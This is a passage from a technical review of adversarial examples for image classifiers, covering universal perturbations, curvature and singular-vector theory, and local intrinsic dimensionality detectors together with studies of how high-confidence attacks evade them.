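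A person who walks parallel to a long straight wall, one metre away, never reaches it. In a round room, a person who walks in a straight line parallel to the nearest part of the wall soon reaches the wall, whether they go left or right. If the room has radius $R$ and the person starts a distance $D$ from the wall, they reach it after walking a distance of $\sqrt{2RD - D^2}$.

The second theorem assumes that there is a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions in which this happens for almost every image. For all but a share $\beta$ of the directions in $S$, the region with the original label must fit inside a disc in the plane of the cut, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the disc's edge bends. This must be true out to the full length of the perturbation, not only at the nearest boundary point. There is then a single vector, with a single sign, that satisfies

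$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

and changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images. The theorem makes no assumption about the normals.

The second term is roughly the distance the image must move sideways to reach the boundary. The first term is there because a random $v$ also has a component along the normal, which may carry the image away from the boundary. That component shrinks as $m$ grows, so a larger shared subspace lowers the curved bound but raises the flat bound, because only the component along the normal can carry an image across a flat boundary.

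### Illustration: a gentle bend

Suppose that each photograph is again 52 from its boundary, and that the boundary now curves around it with a radius of 8,000 in every direction of a 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector of norm 2,000 from that subspace moves the image across the boundary unless its component along the normal points away from the boundary and is larger than about 200. The standard deviation of that component is also 200, so the vector succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 40% for a flat boundary.

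The radius of 8,000 comes from working backwards from the measured 85%, so the match is not evidence for the model. It does show how slight the bend can be, since the radius is four times the length of the perturbation. The theorem is again more cautious and guarantees 85% only at a norm of about 4,600. (The paper describes the disc's radius as $1/\kappa$, but its formula corresponds to half that, which is the value used here.)

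The boundary must curve this much in only relatively few directions, and different images must share them. If it curved this much in every direction, random noise would be as effective as a universal perturbation, and noise of norm 2,000 would change nearly every label. Noise of that size changed only about 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

### Measuring the curvature of real networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such directions in LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the Hessian there, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends in every direction. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions in which the average bend was most positive.

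On 1,000 validation images that had played no part in the search, the boundary also curved towards the data along random directions from this subspace, provided that the subspace had few enough dimensions. This doesn't fully confirm the theorem's assumption, because the team measured only the average curvature at the nearest boundary point. The assumption covers nearly all images and directions, and the boundary out to the full length of the perturbation.

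In a more practical test, the team used random vectors from the subspace as perturbations, scaled to one-fifth of the norm required for random noise to fool LeNet on most images. When the subspace had few dimensions, these vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm's perturbation changed about as many, but required at least 2,000 training images to do so. Random vectors from the subspace of normals, the choice that follows from the flat model, did not reach such rates.

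The 2016 algorithm does not look for curved directions, but the team also found curvature along its universal perturbations. In cross-sections of CaffeNet's and LeNet's decision boundaries, the boundaries bent strongly around the images along these perturbations and were almost flat along random directions.

Different networks share this subspace to some extent. The subspaces computed for LeNet and Network in Network, another CIFAR-10 classifier, contain directions that nearly coincide, which would be very unlikely for two random subspaces. A direction computed for CaffeNet also gave positive curvature for VGG-16 in most of the cuts that the paper shows. The team attributes the transfer of universal perturbations between networks to this similarity.

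In the curved model, the boundary encloses the region with the original label along the shared directions, and the other labels lie outside. A universal perturbation therefore moves an image out of an enclosed region, which is almost the reverse of moving it into an adversarial pocket. The region outside may still have an edge further away, since the theorem describes the boundary only as far as the perturbation reaches.

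### Universal perturbations from a layer's singular vectors

In the same year, Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets computed universal perturbations without using the decision boundary. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, they tried to disturb the output of one hidden layer as much as possible, assuming that the disturbance would grow in later layers and change the label.

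For a small perturbation $v$, the change in the output of layer $i$ is approximately

$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v.$$

The Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is a matrix that lists how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each number in the image. To find one perturbation for a whole batch of images, the authors stack the images' Jacobians into a tall matrix $J$ and solve

$$\max_v \|Jv\|_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty = 10.$$

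The $q$-norm is the $q$-th root of the sum of the $q$-th powers of the entries' absolute values, so a large $q$ gives most of the weight to the outputs that change most. When both norms are the L2 norm, the solution is the ordinary first singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets used $q = 10$ in their main experiments.

The full matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes to store. A version of the power method avoids this, because it needs only the products of $J$ and its transpose with a vector, which standard deep-learning software can compute directly. Starting from a random vector, it repeats

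$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1},$$

with $\psi_q$ acting on each entry separately. The product $Jv$ gives the layer's response, $\psi_q$ amplifies the largest parts of it, and $J^{\top}$ traces these back to the pixels. Taking the sign then sets every number to $+1$ or $-1$, and multiplying the final vector by 10 gives the perturbation. With a single image, and the loss in place of the hidden layer, this becomes the fast gradient sign method.

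With the same 64 images for every network, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG-19, and changing $q$ to 5 raised the rate to about 63%. In the authors' own comparison, the 2016 algorithm reached roughly 20% from 128 images in ten minutes, while theirs reached 60% from 32 images in about one minute. They estimate that the older algorithm would need some 3,000 images to match that rate.

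So few images can be enough to compute the perturbation only if the directions that a layer magnifies are much the same from one photograph to the next. These directions also seem similar across networks. The perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the perturbations made for those networks did. Its pattern resembles edges, and the authors suspect that it disrupts edge detection in the early layers. If so, the explanation would lie in the features that the networks learn.

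Khrulkov and Oseledets also propose the largest singular value as a measure of a network's vulnerability, but their figures support this only loosely. In VGG-19, the layer that produced the best perturbation had a singular value of 785, while a layer with a value of 3,064 produced a perturbation with a fooling rate of 52%. In the four layers they list for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has larger singular values than VGG-19, but its best fooling rate is lower.

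The search cannot distinguish $v$ from $-v$, which matters for the 50% limit. $Jv$ and $-Jv$ have the same norm, so the random starting vector decides which one the search returns. If both fool VGG-19 on about 60% of images, at least 20% of the images must change label under both, as would happen if those images had boundaries on opposite sides. The paper doesn't report a separate test of the reversed vector.

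*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many numbers in the image the perturbation may change.

### Conditions that guarantee a low-dimensional attack

The curvature condition is hard to check because it refers to the nearest boundary point of every image. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) raised this objection and looked for conditions on the network's gradient at the images themselves. They consider a two-label classifier with a score $f$ that assigns one label when $f(x) > 0$ and the other when $f(x) \le 0$. The attacker wants to move inputs from the positive side to the other with a step of L2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ within a $k$-dimensional subspace $V$.

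Whether this is possible depends on the margin,

$$m_f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

which is the distance to the boundary when $f$ is linear. Their main theorem has three conditions.

- The subspace is aligned with the gradients. For at least a share $1-\delta$ of the positive inputs, the part of the unit gradient that lies in $V$ has length at least $\alpha$.
- Gradients are strong. For at least a share $1-\gamma$ of those inputs, $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \ge g$.
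- The gradient changes smoothly. Between any two points, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

For any $\varepsilon$ up to $\alpha g / L$, the share of positive inputs that the attacker can move across the boundary, averaged over $V$ if it is random, is then at least

$$\mathbb{P}\big(m_f(x) \le \alpha\varepsilon/2\big) - \delta - \gamma.$$

Let $p$ be the length of the gradient's projection onto $V$. A step of length $s$ in the direction opposite to this projection would lower a linear score by $ps$. The slope may weaken along the way, but smoothness limits the resulting shortfall to $Ls^2/2$. If $s$ is at most $p/L$, the shortfall is at most half of $ps$, so the score falls by at least $ps/2$, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from.

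For a linear score, the slope never weakens, and the 2 disappears. Suppose that 150,528-dimensional inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so their typical norm is 388, and that a flat boundary passes through the centre. An attacker restricted to a random 388-dimensional subspace can then change the label of roughly 68% of the positive inputs with a step of only about 20.

The universal case is $k = 1$, where $V$ is a line. A random line is of little use, because its typical alignment with a gradient is only $1/\sqrt{d}$. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a suitable line exists when the gradients of different inputs concentrate around a common one. Let $s_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the unit gradients, which is the share of their total squared length that lies along the best single line. For any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s_1}$, the alignment condition holds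 with

$$\delta = \frac{1-s_1}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If $s_1$ were 0.9, for example, at least 87% of the inputs would have an alignment of at least 0.5.

This one-dimensional result is weaker than a universal perturbation in the usual sense, which adds the same vector to every image. Here all inputs move along the same line, but each may use its own sign and length. The theorem also covers only inputs that start on one side of the boundary. It therefore explains why a shared line exists, but not how one fixed vector can fool a network on 85% of images from a thousand classes.

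The limit on $\varepsilon$ matters for the pocket hypothesis. Dohmatob and colleagues show that they cannot drop it in general, using a classifier whose target label fills only a ball. From many starting points, a step confined to a subspace misses the ball no matter how long the step is, so an attack limited to a few directions can fail completely against an enclosed pocket. They also prove an upper limit on the success rate when the whole target region is convex, as a ball or a half-space is.

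### Which of these conditions have been checked

Dohmatob and colleagues proved the conditions on strength and smoothness for very wide networks in which training changes only the last layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They could not extend the proof from these simplified networks to fully trained ones, or to more than two labels.

For trained networks, they tested the prediction instead. They attacked a LeNet trained to separate handwritten 0s from 8s, using perturbations from random subspaces of various sizes, and the success rate was above the predicted minimum every time. They then computed the gradients of 1,000 examples. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, so the gradients were concentrated along a single line, and moving unseen test images along it fooled the network at a rate that rose quickly with $\varepsilon$.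 Attack success rates on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 also stayed above the predicted minimum.

These experiments test the alignment of the gradients directly, but not their smoothness. The predicted curves come from a second theorem, which limits how much the gradient may change within a given radius, with the change set to zero and the radius to infinity. This treats the trained network as linear. The measured rates still exceeded the predictions, so the linear formula gave a safe lower estimate for these networks, though no one had shown that it must.

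## Ma and colleagues measure the dimension of adversarial regions, 2018

The geometric work of 2016 and 2017 mostly described how far the decision boundary is from ordinary images, which way its normals point and how it bends. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) studied the far side of the boundary. They defined an adversarial region as a connected region around an adversarial example in which every point misleads the classifier in a similar way. Such regions exist in the input space and in each layer's activation space, where an image's coordinates are the outputs of that layer's units.

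From earlier papers they collected four "known properties" of these regions:

- The regions have low probability, so natural inputs hardly ever fall in them.
- They are contiguous and extend in many dimensions.
- They lie off the data manifold but close to it.
- Their class make-up differs from that of the nearest part of the manifold. For example, the network sees macaws in a region whose nearest natural images are all coffeepots.

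The list combines two formerly rival accounts, taking low probability from Szegedy's team and contiguity from Goodfellow's. "Known" is too strong for the third property, because nobody can locate the manifold of natural images precisely enough to check it. In a later experiment that counts against the property, described in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trained a network to generate handwritten digits and then searched only among the images it could produce. They found adversarial digits there, at about one and a half times the usual distortion. A generator's output only approximates the true manifold, but the result suggests that adversarial examples can lie very near or even on it.

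### Detection by density

If adversarial regions are improbable, an obvious way to recognise them is to measure how densely natural data surround an input. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, did this with kernel density. For an image $x$ that the network labels $t$, they computed

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

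Here $X_t$ is the set of training images with label $t$, and $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. The sum is large when $\phi(x)$ is close to the activations of many training images with label $t$.

Depending on the attack, 90% to 99% of adversarial MNIST digits had a lower density than the digits they came from. For CIFAR-10 the range was 70% to 99%. Density was measured in the last hidden layer, so these figures support "low probability", in the sense of rare in the data, only for that layer and not for the input space.

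Feinman's team also sketched a case in which density would fail to detect an adversarial example. The surface formed by the wrong class's data has a dent, which they call a "pocket" after Szegedy's team. The adversarial example sits inside the dent, close to natural data of that class. This pocket is a hollow in the data, rather than an isolated hole in the classifier's decision region.

For such cases they added a second measure, Bayesian uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on each image, switching off a random half of the units in certain layers each time, and recorded how much the output varied. Adversarial images usually gave more variable outputs than the originals, but when an attack continued well past the decision boundary, only 4% of its CIFAR-10 images did.

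The usual score for such a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 50%. Over all attacks, the detector that combined density and uncertainty scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

Ma and colleagues objected that density ignores how the neighbours are arranged. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, a mean distance of 0.19 to their nearest neighbours, and a kernel density of 0.92, so none of these three density measures separates them. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) does, with an estimate of 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. The example proves that density can fail, but experiments are needed to show how often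 it fails on real attacks.

### From the volume of a ball to a local dimension

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so two measurements of volume are enough to recover the dimension:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

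For the disc this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$.

LID applies the same idea to data, with probability in place of volume. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The LID of $x$ at distance $r$ compares $F$ at that distance with $F$ slightly further out:

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

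The LID of $x$ is the limit of this quantity as $r$ shrinks to zero. If the data fill an $m$-dimensional surface evenly around $x$, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. Real data are less regular, so the result is rarely a whole number.

In practice there is only a finite sample, and the estimate uses the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose that $F$ grows like $r^m$ out to the furthest of them. Apart from terms without $m$, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is then

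$$k \ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum likelihood estimate that Ma's team used:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51, −0.22 and 0. They average −0.65, so the estimate is about 1.5. The number of neighbours grows in proportion to the distance, as it would along a line, so the natural answer is 1. The estimate is higher because there are so few neighbours, and twenty evenly spaced ones would give 1.14.

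If a point instead has neighbours at distances 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the logarithms average −0.108 and the estimate is about 9.2. This point has no neighbours closer than 0.8 and five between 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern typical of high dimensions. In a nine-dimensional ball of radius 1, only 13% of the volume is within 0.8 of the centre, compared with 64% of the area of a flat disc.

The estimate uses only ratios of distances, so moving all five of the second point's neighbours a third closer doesn't change it. They would then be between 0.53 and 0.67 away, with an average of 0.6, the same as for the first point. The estimated dimension would still be 1.5 at the first point and 9.2 at the second. This is how Ma's illustration can have equal densities and unequal dimensions.

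The estimates are noisy. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) point out in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* that the variance grows with the square of the dimension and shrinks in proportion to the number of neighbours, $k$. The typical error is therefore the dimension divided by $\sqrt{k}$, which is about 4 for the second point. With 20 neighbours, the error would still be 22% of the dimension.

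### Why an adversarial input should score higher

Ma and colleagues start from a natural image $x$ on a low-dimensional surface $S$. The theoretical LID of $x$ is the dimension of $S$. An attack can usually change every pixel value in the image, so the perturbed image $x'$ probably leaves $S$ for the surrounding space, which has far more dimensions. They conclude that the theoretical LID of $x'$, which they equate with the dimension of its adversarial region, is far greater than that of $x$.

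They then argue that an estimate from real neighbours should reveal this. Some neighbours of $x'$ will lie on $S$, because $x'$ is close to it. But if almost all of them did, $x'$ would probably not be adversarial, so others must lie on the surfaces of other classes. Together these neighbours "are likely to span" a space of much higher dimension than any one surface, which should raise the estimate. This step is intuition, and the paper's conclusion calls the theoretical account initial.

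The weak point is that LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance rather than how many directions they span. Two crossing lines span a plane, but the amount of data within distance $r$ of the crossing still grows in proportion to $r$, so the LID there is 1. Adding more surfaces through a point does not by itself raise its LID.

A gap between the point and the data does raise it. Suppose the data fill a flat $m$-dimensional surface evenly and $x'$ hovers at a height $h$ above it. A ball of radius $r$ around $x'$ cuts the surface in a disc of radius $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$, so $F(r)$ is proportional to $(r^2-h^2)^{m/2}$ and

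$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = m\,\frac{r^2}{r^2-h^2}.$$

For a point 0.8 above an ordinary two-dimensional sheet of data in three-dimensional space, the value at radius 1 is 5.6. No data lie closer to the point than its height $h$ above the sheet, so the limit in the formal definition does not exist. The estimate can still be computed, but it depends on the height of the gap relative to the distance of the neighbours. If the neighbours are ten times as far away as the gap is high, the gap raises the value by only 1%.

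Ma's team always chose neighbours from normal images, even when scoring an adversarial image $x'$. The estimate therefore describes how normal images are arranged around $x'$. It does not measure how far the region of wrong labels extends, because the calculation uses no other point from that region.

### The detector

Ma and colleagues used three convolutional networks, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each network, they discarded the test images it already misclassified, then used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. The procedure has four steps.

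1. Take a minibatch of 100 normal images. Make an adversarial copy of each, and a noisy copy with a random change of matching size.
2. Feed all 300 images through the network and record the output of every layer.
3. For each image and each layer, find the nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images, 20 of them for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, and compute the LID estimate. The CIFAR-10 network gives 26 estimates per image, counting the input itself.
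4. Train a logistic regression on these lists. It gives each layer a weight, adds up the weighted estimates and converts the total into a probability that the image is adversarial.

The noisy copies belong to the harmless class. They stop the detector from succeeding merely by noticing that an image has changed.

The team tested five attacks. The fast gradient method takes a single step. Two iterative attacks repeat small gradient steps; one stops as soon as the label changes, and the other continues for 50 steps. The fourth attack changes a few pixels, two at a time. The fifth, by Carlini and Wagner, uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful change. All five compute a new perturbation for every image, so none is universal. The table gives the AUC of the LID detector and of a detector that combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty.

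| Data and detector | One step | Iterative, stops at boundary | Iterative, 50 steps | Few pixels | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, density and uncertainty | 82.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, LID | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty | 70.4% | 81.3% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
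| SVHN, density and uncertainty | 86.9% | 83.6% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| SVHN, LID | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

LID scored higher in every column, but not always by the "large margins" the paper claims. The advantage was over 10 points for the one-step attack and about one point or less for several others. Density alone did worst against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 65%.

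Perturbation size does not explain which attacks the detector recognised most reliably. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation attack made the smallest changes of the five attacks, with an average L2 norm of 0.37 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The one-step attack's changes were seven times as large by the same measure, but the detector recognised them far less reliably.

For the optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, the LID of adversarial images was distinguishable from that of normal and noisy images only in the fully connected layers near the output. It differed most in the final layer, which converts scores into probabilities. The estimates did not separate adversarial images from the others in the input space or the convolutional layers. The hovering point suggests that this is because the perturbation is tiny compared with the distances between photographs, so it hardly changes the ratios of the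 distances. Later layers magnify the perturbation but not the matching noise, and in the final layer noisy and normal images had almost identical LID scores.

### From one attack to another

Real attackers don't announce their method, so the team trained detectors on one-step CIFAR-10 examples and tested them on the other attacks.

| Measure, trained on the one-step attack | Iterative, stops at boundary | Iterative, 50 steps | Few pixels | Optimisation |
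|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 69.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 81.7% | 2.7% | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| LID | 82.3% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 93.3% |

LID scored 0 to 8 points lower than when it was trained on the attack being tested. Bayesian uncertainty had an AUC of 2.7% on the 50-step attack. It almost always ranked the adversarial image as the less suspicious one, because those images lie so far past the boundary that the network classifies them with high confidence.

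The team took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with "similar dimensional properties". But kernel density transferred nearly as well to three of the four attacks, so the attacks may share something more general, such as distance from the training data.

They also tried an attack designed to evade the detector. It added the LID score to the quantity that the optimisation attack minimises:

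$$\min_{x'}\; \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big).$$

The first loss rewards a wrong label, the second rewards a low LID at the layer just before the final probabilities, and $\alpha$ balances both against the size of the change. On 1,000 images per dataset, the attack failed every time against the full detector. Against a version that used only that layer, it failed on 100% of MNIST digits, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. A similar attack on kernel density had worked well, so the team concluded that LID was harder to evade.

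### Attacks that ignore the detector

Athalye and colleagues took the same numbers as a warning that the optimisation attack had probably become stuck. The attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so it should eventually succeed on every image, if necessary by turning it into a picture of something else. They traced the problem to the LID score's dependence on nearest neighbours. The score's gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but as the image changes, other images become its nearest neighbours, and the gradient doesn't account for them.

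They therefore left LID out of the search and made adversarial examples that the network would misclassify with high confidence. In the optimisation attack, the setting $\kappa$ controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the next highest. With $\kappa = 0$, the image stops at the boundary, where two labels are about equally likely. With $\kappa = 20$, the wrong label is about 485 million times as likely as the runner-up.

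On CIFAR-10 the high-confidence attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% while changing no pixel by more than 0.015, or about four intensity levels. (A summary table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031.) The detector judged 97% of the attack's images harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The attack evaded the detector without using it. Ma and colleagues had told the team that they never meant LID as a defence, and in their own paper they leave high-confidence attacks to future work.

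Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether training on high-confidence examples would fix the detector. They trained one detector for each of five confidence levels, using the same attack it would be tested on, and another on a mixture of all five. The table shows the percentage of the optimisation attack's examples that each detector caught.

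| Required lead $\kappa$ | MNIST, same level | MNIST, mixed levels | CIFAR-10, same level | CIFAR-10, mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 44.8% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 31.1% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

At $\kappa = 0$, detection on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 99.1%, which agrees with Ma's results. On MNIST the AUC was 89.2%, ten points below Ma's figure. At $\kappa = 20$ and above, even a detector trained on the right examples missed more than half of them. Training on the mixture halved the CIFAR-10 rate at $\kappa = 0$ but hardly changed it at $\kappa = 20$ and above. On MNIST it lowered the rate at every level except $\kappa = 30$, where the rate stayed about the same.

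The last layers may explain this. The network usually classifies normal images confidently, so their final outputs cluster together. An adversarial image that stops at the boundary between two classes falls between clusters, which raises its LID. If the network misclassifies the image more confidently, the image moves into the wrong class's cluster, where its neighbours look ordinary. Even higher confidence may move it out the other side of the cluster, which would fit the partial recovery on MNIST at $\kappa = 40$ and how easily LID found the 50-step attack. A logistic regression gives each layer a single weight, so it would struggle to flag images on both sides of a cluster but not those inside it. Neither team tested this explanation.

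Lu's team also tried the elastic-net attack, which favours changes with a small sum of absolute values. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 43% or 65% of the elastic-net examples, depending on the rule for choosing among successful perturbations, compared with 89% of the optimisation attack's examples. Fairly small differences between attacks therefore affected the detection rate even at low confidence.

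### Examples made for another network

In their last experiment, Lu and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a different network and tested them on the one that the detector protected. Detection rates were as low as 1%, for the optimisation attack at $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, but the protected network still classified 96.3% of those images correctly, so there was little to detect. Even at $\kappa = 40$, it classified about 84% of them correctly.

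The MNIST results are more damaging. At $\kappa = 40$ the transferred examples reduced the network's accuracy to 5.2% for the optimisation attack and 1.8% for the elastic-net attack, and the detectors caught 36% and 31% of them respectively. About 61% and 68% of the examples therefore fooled the network and passed the detector (calculated from these figures). Each detector had been trained on examples from the same attack at the same confidence, but those examples were made for the network it protected.

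*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that reran many detectors, found that LID outperformed the combination of density and uncertainty against most attacks but was ineffective against very small perturbations. Distance-based detectors generally did poorly on Tiny ImageNet, a higher-dimensional dataset. LID also raised many false alarms on every dataset except MNIST when its training examples came from certain strong attacks.

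Lorenz and colleagues used the same distances but did not combine them into a single number. For each layer they recorded all $k$ values of $-\ln(r_i/r_k)$ separately, a list they call multiLID, and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which can learn more complicated rules. They report perfect or nearly perfect detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for six common attacks. They trained and tested on each attack separately, with only 400 test images per attack, and all six attacks again make a separate perturbation for each image. The scores show that the distances contain a lot of information about known attacks, but not how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

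LID was a good baseline for detecting the attacks it was trained on, and Ma and colleagues claimed little more than that. It is not a safeguard, because high-confidence adversarial examples evade it even when they are not designed to.

### What a high LID describes

A detector's failure doesn't prove that the description behind it is wrong, because a poor classifier might miss adversarial regions even if they all had a high dimension. But a detector trained on the LID of every layer classified the examples from Athalye's team as normal, and the team asked whether a large LID is a basic feature of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their experiment shows only that the weighted total of the LIDs was normal, not that the LID was normal in each layer. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that high dimension is what makes an example adversarial.

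Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to supply the missing theory. They consider an original point $a$, its perturbed version $b$ and an ordinary reference point $c$. Let $s$ be the distance from $b$ to $a$ and $y$ the distance from $b$ to $c$. For a large enough sample, they prove that

$$\frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s+\eta)} \;\le\; \mathrm{LID}(b) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s-\eta)},$$

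where $F_b$ is the distribution of distances from $b$ and $\eta$ is a small positive number. Apart from $\eta$, both sides are the two-ball formula for dimension, with one ball reaching to $a$ and the other to $c$.

The authors argue that a longer perturbation raises the bounds, because it lowers the ratio $y/s$ and so shrinks the denominator. But the numerator can shrink too, so the formula alone does not establish that the bounds rise. The theorem also assumes that data exist arbitrarily close to $b$, which is false if $b$ lies off the data surface.

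Their experiment is better evidence. They moved 50 points from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction that increased the error most, and the estimated LID rose with the length of the move. The moves ranged up to two and a half times the distance to the reference image, and the bounds became unstable near zero, where imperceptible changes lie. The result supports a link between LID and distance from the data for large perturbations, but that link would also hold for a large change that did not fool the network.

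Lorenz's team found a more direct sign of the same gap when they compared the distance profiles of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images with those of 100 images attacked in one step. The clean images' nearest neighbours were closer, relative to the furthest of the $k$ neighbours, than those of the attacked images. The LID estimates also had a long upper tail, so some clean images scored high. A high score therefore often means that a point has no close neighbours, whatever the dimension of its surroundings.

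This sign may not be specific to adversarial examples. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applies multiLID to generated images, which nobody has altered to fool a classifier. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that its measure, based on distance from each class's average activations, beat LID at recognising inputs from unfamiliar datasets in every test. One would expect this result if distance from the data matters more than dimension.

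Recent work has not settled on one interpretation. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) describes adversarial examples as lying in improbable, high-dimensional regions, and tracks LID through the layers of two speech models under adversarial and harmless perturbations of equal strength. *GradID* (2025) calls the rise in local dimension a common hypothesis and proposes that the gradients produced by adversarial inputs have a *lower* dimension than those of natural inputs. The two ideas are compatible because they concern different spaces. A dimension reported for an adversarial example therefore means little without the space and the neighbours used to estimate it.

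*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* also casts doubt on the estimators, arguing from theory and experiments that the common ones do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations. Ma's plots of adversarial and normal images rescale LID to run from 0 to 1, so they show which images scored higher but not how many dimensions any region has. A biased estimator can still rank images correctly, which is enough for a detector but not for a claim about dimension.

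Nobody appears to have tested LID on universal perturbations, but the definition already implies something about them. Adding the same vector $v$ to every image leaves all the distances between the images unchanged:

$$\|(x_i+v)-(x_j+v)\| = \|x_i-x_j\|.$$

The perturbed photographs are therefore an exact copy of the original data, apart from pixels that reach the limits of their range, and each has the same LID in the input space as its original. If the perturbation fools the network on 85% of them, most of this copy lies in regions of changed labels, yet its dimension is no higher than that of natural images. The LID could rise if it were measured against the clean photographs instead, though probably very little. By the formula for the hovering point, a perturbation of norm 2,000 at right angles to the data would raise it by about 1% if the nearest clean photographs were 20,000 away. Hidden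 layers could behave differently, since they do not preserve distances.

Neither result would show how far the adversarial region extends, because LID in the input space depends only on where the data are, not on the labels the network assigns. Measuring its extent requires moving through the region and recording the labels, as Tramèr's team did with perpendicular perturbations and Moosavi-Dezfooli's team did with random vectors from a shared subspace.

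## Unlearned space or learned features, the evidence since 2018

LID depends on where the data lie and not on the labels, so it cannot explain why a network gives a wrong label. Perhaps training never constrained the network's outputs in an adversarial region, and the label there is an accident of extrapolation. Or perhaps the label reflects patterns that the network learned from real images and that people don't notice. A learned pattern should help a second network classify real images, whereas an accident of extrapolation should not.

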